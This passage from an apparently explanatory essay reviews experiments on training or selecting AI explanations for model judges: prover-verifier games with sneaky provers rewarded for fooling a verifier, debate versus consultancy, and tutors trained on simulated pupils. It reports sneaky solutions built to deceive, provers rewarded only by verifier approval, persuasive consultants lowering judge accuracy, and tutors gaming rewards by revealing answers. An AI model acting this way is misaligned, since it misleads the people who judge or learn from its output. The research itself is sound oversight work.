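| Rewarded for convincing the verifier, final round | About half of that improvement | About the same as at the starting point |

The training kept solutions easy to judge as the prover got better at mathematics, but didn't make them easier to judge than they were at the start. These solutions were clearly better for people than those of a prover trained only for correct answers, but that prover is a weak baseline. Its solutions grew long, worked each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training it earlier, when its solutions were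 less accurate but easier to read.

The change from round to round is more informative. People's accuracy rose over successive rounds and ended level with the starting point, so solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to judge than those of the untrained prover. Both models started each round from the same initial weights, and the planned difference between rounds was the data used to train the verifier. This suggests that people can judge solutions more accurately when the prover is trained against a stand-in that has already seen many attempts to fool it. But the rounds also differed in length, because each stopped once the sneaky solutions were convincing enough, so the verifier's data may not account for all of the improvement.

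The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was about a tenth of the prover's size, training became unstable. For example, when asked how old a girl's father was, the prover wrote at length about "useful notations" and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They had tuned some settings only for the verifier that was a thousandth of the prover's size, which may have put the other sizes at a disadvantage.

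A pilot with ten people produced two further results. As training went on, people found it harder to spot the errors in sneaky solutions, which suggests that what fools the small model also tends to fool people. In the other test, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not its answers were correct. The prover's accuracy could then fall below 20%, and people judged its solutions no more accurately in later rounds. But participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected both results, and the paper calls the pilot potentially flawed.

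### What newer versions measured

Half of the possible improvement in accuracy is a lot to lose for readable solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with a "translator" that turns a fixed solver's work into a form that a weaker model can check. The translator's accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while the older method's was 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Because a rewriting model doesn't have to find the answer, it has more freedom than a solver to adapt its text to the verifier, so testing with people matters at least as much here as in the original work.

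Grade-school mathematics is also unusually easy to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had pairs of models discuss 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. One model proposed an answer and the other questioned it. When Google's Gemini checked OpenAI's GPT, it accepted 73.5% of true initial answers unchanged and 36.9% of false ones. When Anthropic's small Haiku model checked its larger Sonnet, the figures were 25.0% and 32.1%, so Haiku's acceptance was no sign that an answer was true. One possible reason is that Haiku lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Training a teacher to win such a verifier's acceptance would not reward it for being right.

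### Arguments selected to persuade a model judge

Prover-verifier games use known right answers in training. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that works without them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who couldn't see the story read the debate and picked an answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified.

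At each turn, the debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. This process selects arguments to suit a model recipient, but the selection is mild, as in the 16-candidate row of the invented example, and it doesn't change the debater's weights.

The comparison was "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The model's assigned answer was wrong half the time.

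| What the judge had | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two possible answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate helped both model and human judges most, raising accuracy by 28 points for each. Consultancy raised accuracy by 6 points for model judges and 18 for human judges, so anyone who relied on model judges would have underestimated its benefit to people by two-thirds. People's accuracy with debate was close to the 89% that human readers with access to the story had scored on similar questions in an earlier study.

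The human result comes from 953 judgements by 21 people. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 and kept those who agreed with other judges and gave good explanations of their choices. Debate beat consultancy whether people only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or took part in the conversation (p = 0.048). Taking part didn't make people more accurate in debates.

Khan and colleagues tested how more persuasive arguments affect the accuracy of model judges. More persuasive debaters, who faced an opponent, made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who had no opponent, made them less accurate.

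Some arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let $w_R$ be how often a consultant convinces the judge when arguing for the right answer, and $w_W$ how often it does so when arguing for the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[w_R + (1 - w_W)\big].$$

Suppose the consultant convinces the judge 85% of the time when it is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. The judge is then right 70% of the time. If selection raises those figures to 90% and 70%, the consultant's average success rate rises from 65% to 80%, but the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. A consultant that always convinced the judge would reduce the judge's accuracy to chance, or 50%.

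When both debaters become more persuasive, the judge's accuracy rises if the truthful side benefits more, as happened with the model judges. With human judges, Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy but didn't compare strongly selected arguments with weakly selected ones, so their results don't establish that people would also become more accurate as debaters improve. The debaters did have room to improve, since the most common reason people judged a debate wrongly was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotations.

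An AI system usually explains only its own answer, so an ordinary rationale is more like consultancy than debate. Selecting rationales for how well they convince a model could therefore make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Tutors trained on simulated pupils

A tutor's explanations are meant to help pupils do better on later problems, so measuring the gains in people can take months. This delay makes simulated pupils an attractive source of rewards, but it also makes it easy to stop before testing real pupils.

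*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* classified 88 studies of AI tutoring published up to August 2026. Ten measured learning by real people, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Fourteen studies used simulated students, and none of them measured human learning, according to the review's table. Only two studies both trained a tutor and used simulated students, and they also measured only shorter-term outcomes. Many of the 88 studies did not aim to show that people learn, so the low counts do not all reflect failures.

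One of the 15 studies that trained a tutor measured real learning. Chung and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose the difficulty of each pupil's next exercise. Over five months in high schools, pupils with this adaptive sequence did better on an unassisted final exam than pupils with a fixed one, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a tutoring system. But the training determined which exercises pupils saw, not how the tutor explained them, and the review doesn't list the study among those with simulated students.

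A tutor rewarded for a simulated pupil's immediate success can earn the reward by giving away the answer. The review describes a 2025 study by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues in which stronger rewards for solving the problem at hand led the tutor to reveal more solutions. Stricter teaching requirements reduced the number of problems solved. Real pupils might also solve more problems with such a tutor but learn less, so testing them immediately could miss the harm.

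A pupil simulator that hardly responds to the content of feedback creates a different problem. In Do and colleagues' study, simulated pupils corrected their answers almost as often after advice about the wrong misconception as after advice about the right one. A tutor rewarded for those corrections could easily learn to sound like a teacher without learning to identify the pupil's misconception.

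Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor on their StudentSim simulator. In each episode, the tutor saw a position and a real player's bad move, then wrote some advice. The simulator read the advice and chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better a chess program rated the new move than the old one. For comparison, they trained another tutor with GPT-5.4 playing the pupil. Eight competitive players then rated the advice, without knowing which tutor had written it:

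| Tutor | No misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Suits the pupil (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The percentages correspond to 56, 53 and 67 of 74 ratings, so GPT-5.4's apparent harm to accuracy is a difference of three ratings. StudentSim's advantage is larger, but its reward had extra terms that penalised advice misdescribing the board and rewarded the intended teaching style. Raters scored similar qualities under factual errors and suitability, so these terms, rather than the simulated pupil, could explain most of the improvement. Training with StudentSim's move reward alone would separate their effect from the simulated pupil's.

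No one in that experiment learned chess from the tutors. Advice can be accurate and well written without improving a player's later moves. Yang and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. The next step would be to randomly assign learners to the three tutors and test them a week later on new positions, without advice.

### What might help gains carry over to people

Several features of the successful experiments could explain why optimising explanations for a model, through training or selection, didn't harm people's accuracy. Most of these features have never been varied separately in a test with people.

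| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in learns from explanations that fooled it | People's accuracy rose over the rounds of prover-verifier training | Tested with people in one experiment |
| An opponent argues against false claims | People were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy | Tested with people, but only with mild selection |
| The recipient can check the claims | Mathematics and verified quotations both allowed this | Conjecture |
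| The recipient lacks information that the explainer has | True of debate, but not of prover-verifier games | Conjecture |
| Explanations have to work on varied recipients | Selected debate arguments also helped model judges that had not selected them | Tested on models only |
| People check explanations during training | No comparison in these experiments | Conjecture |

The case for checkable claims is strong even without a direct comparison. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who couldn't see the original couldn't tell. The same would apply to a rationale about a medical study that the reader can't look up.

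Withholding information from a model keeps it from answering out of its own knowledge, so any gain has to come from the explanation. Withholding isn't essential, though, since Kirchner and colleagues' verifier saw the whole problem but was too small to solve it reliably. Current models can solve most problems suitable for lay participants, so a developer who wants a strong model as the stand-in may still have to withhold something.

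Using varied recipients should help against shortcuts that work on only one model. If 1% of explanations contain a shortcut that works on one model, and 1% independently contain one that works on a second, only one in 10,000 will contain both. But models share much of their training data and many tendencies, so their weaknesses will overlap more than that. Adding more language models may therefore offer little protection.

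Testing explanations on people would address the problem most directly, and it works best on the explanations that training favours. In the invented example, a developer who keeps the best of 64 explanations will pick one with a shortcut 47% of the time. Five explanations selected this way would include at least one with a shortcut 96% of the time, compared with 5% for five drawn at random. Each test would need about 560 answers with the explanation and 560 without it to tell a human gain of 8 points from no gain, so a developer could run such tests at a few points during training, but not at every update.
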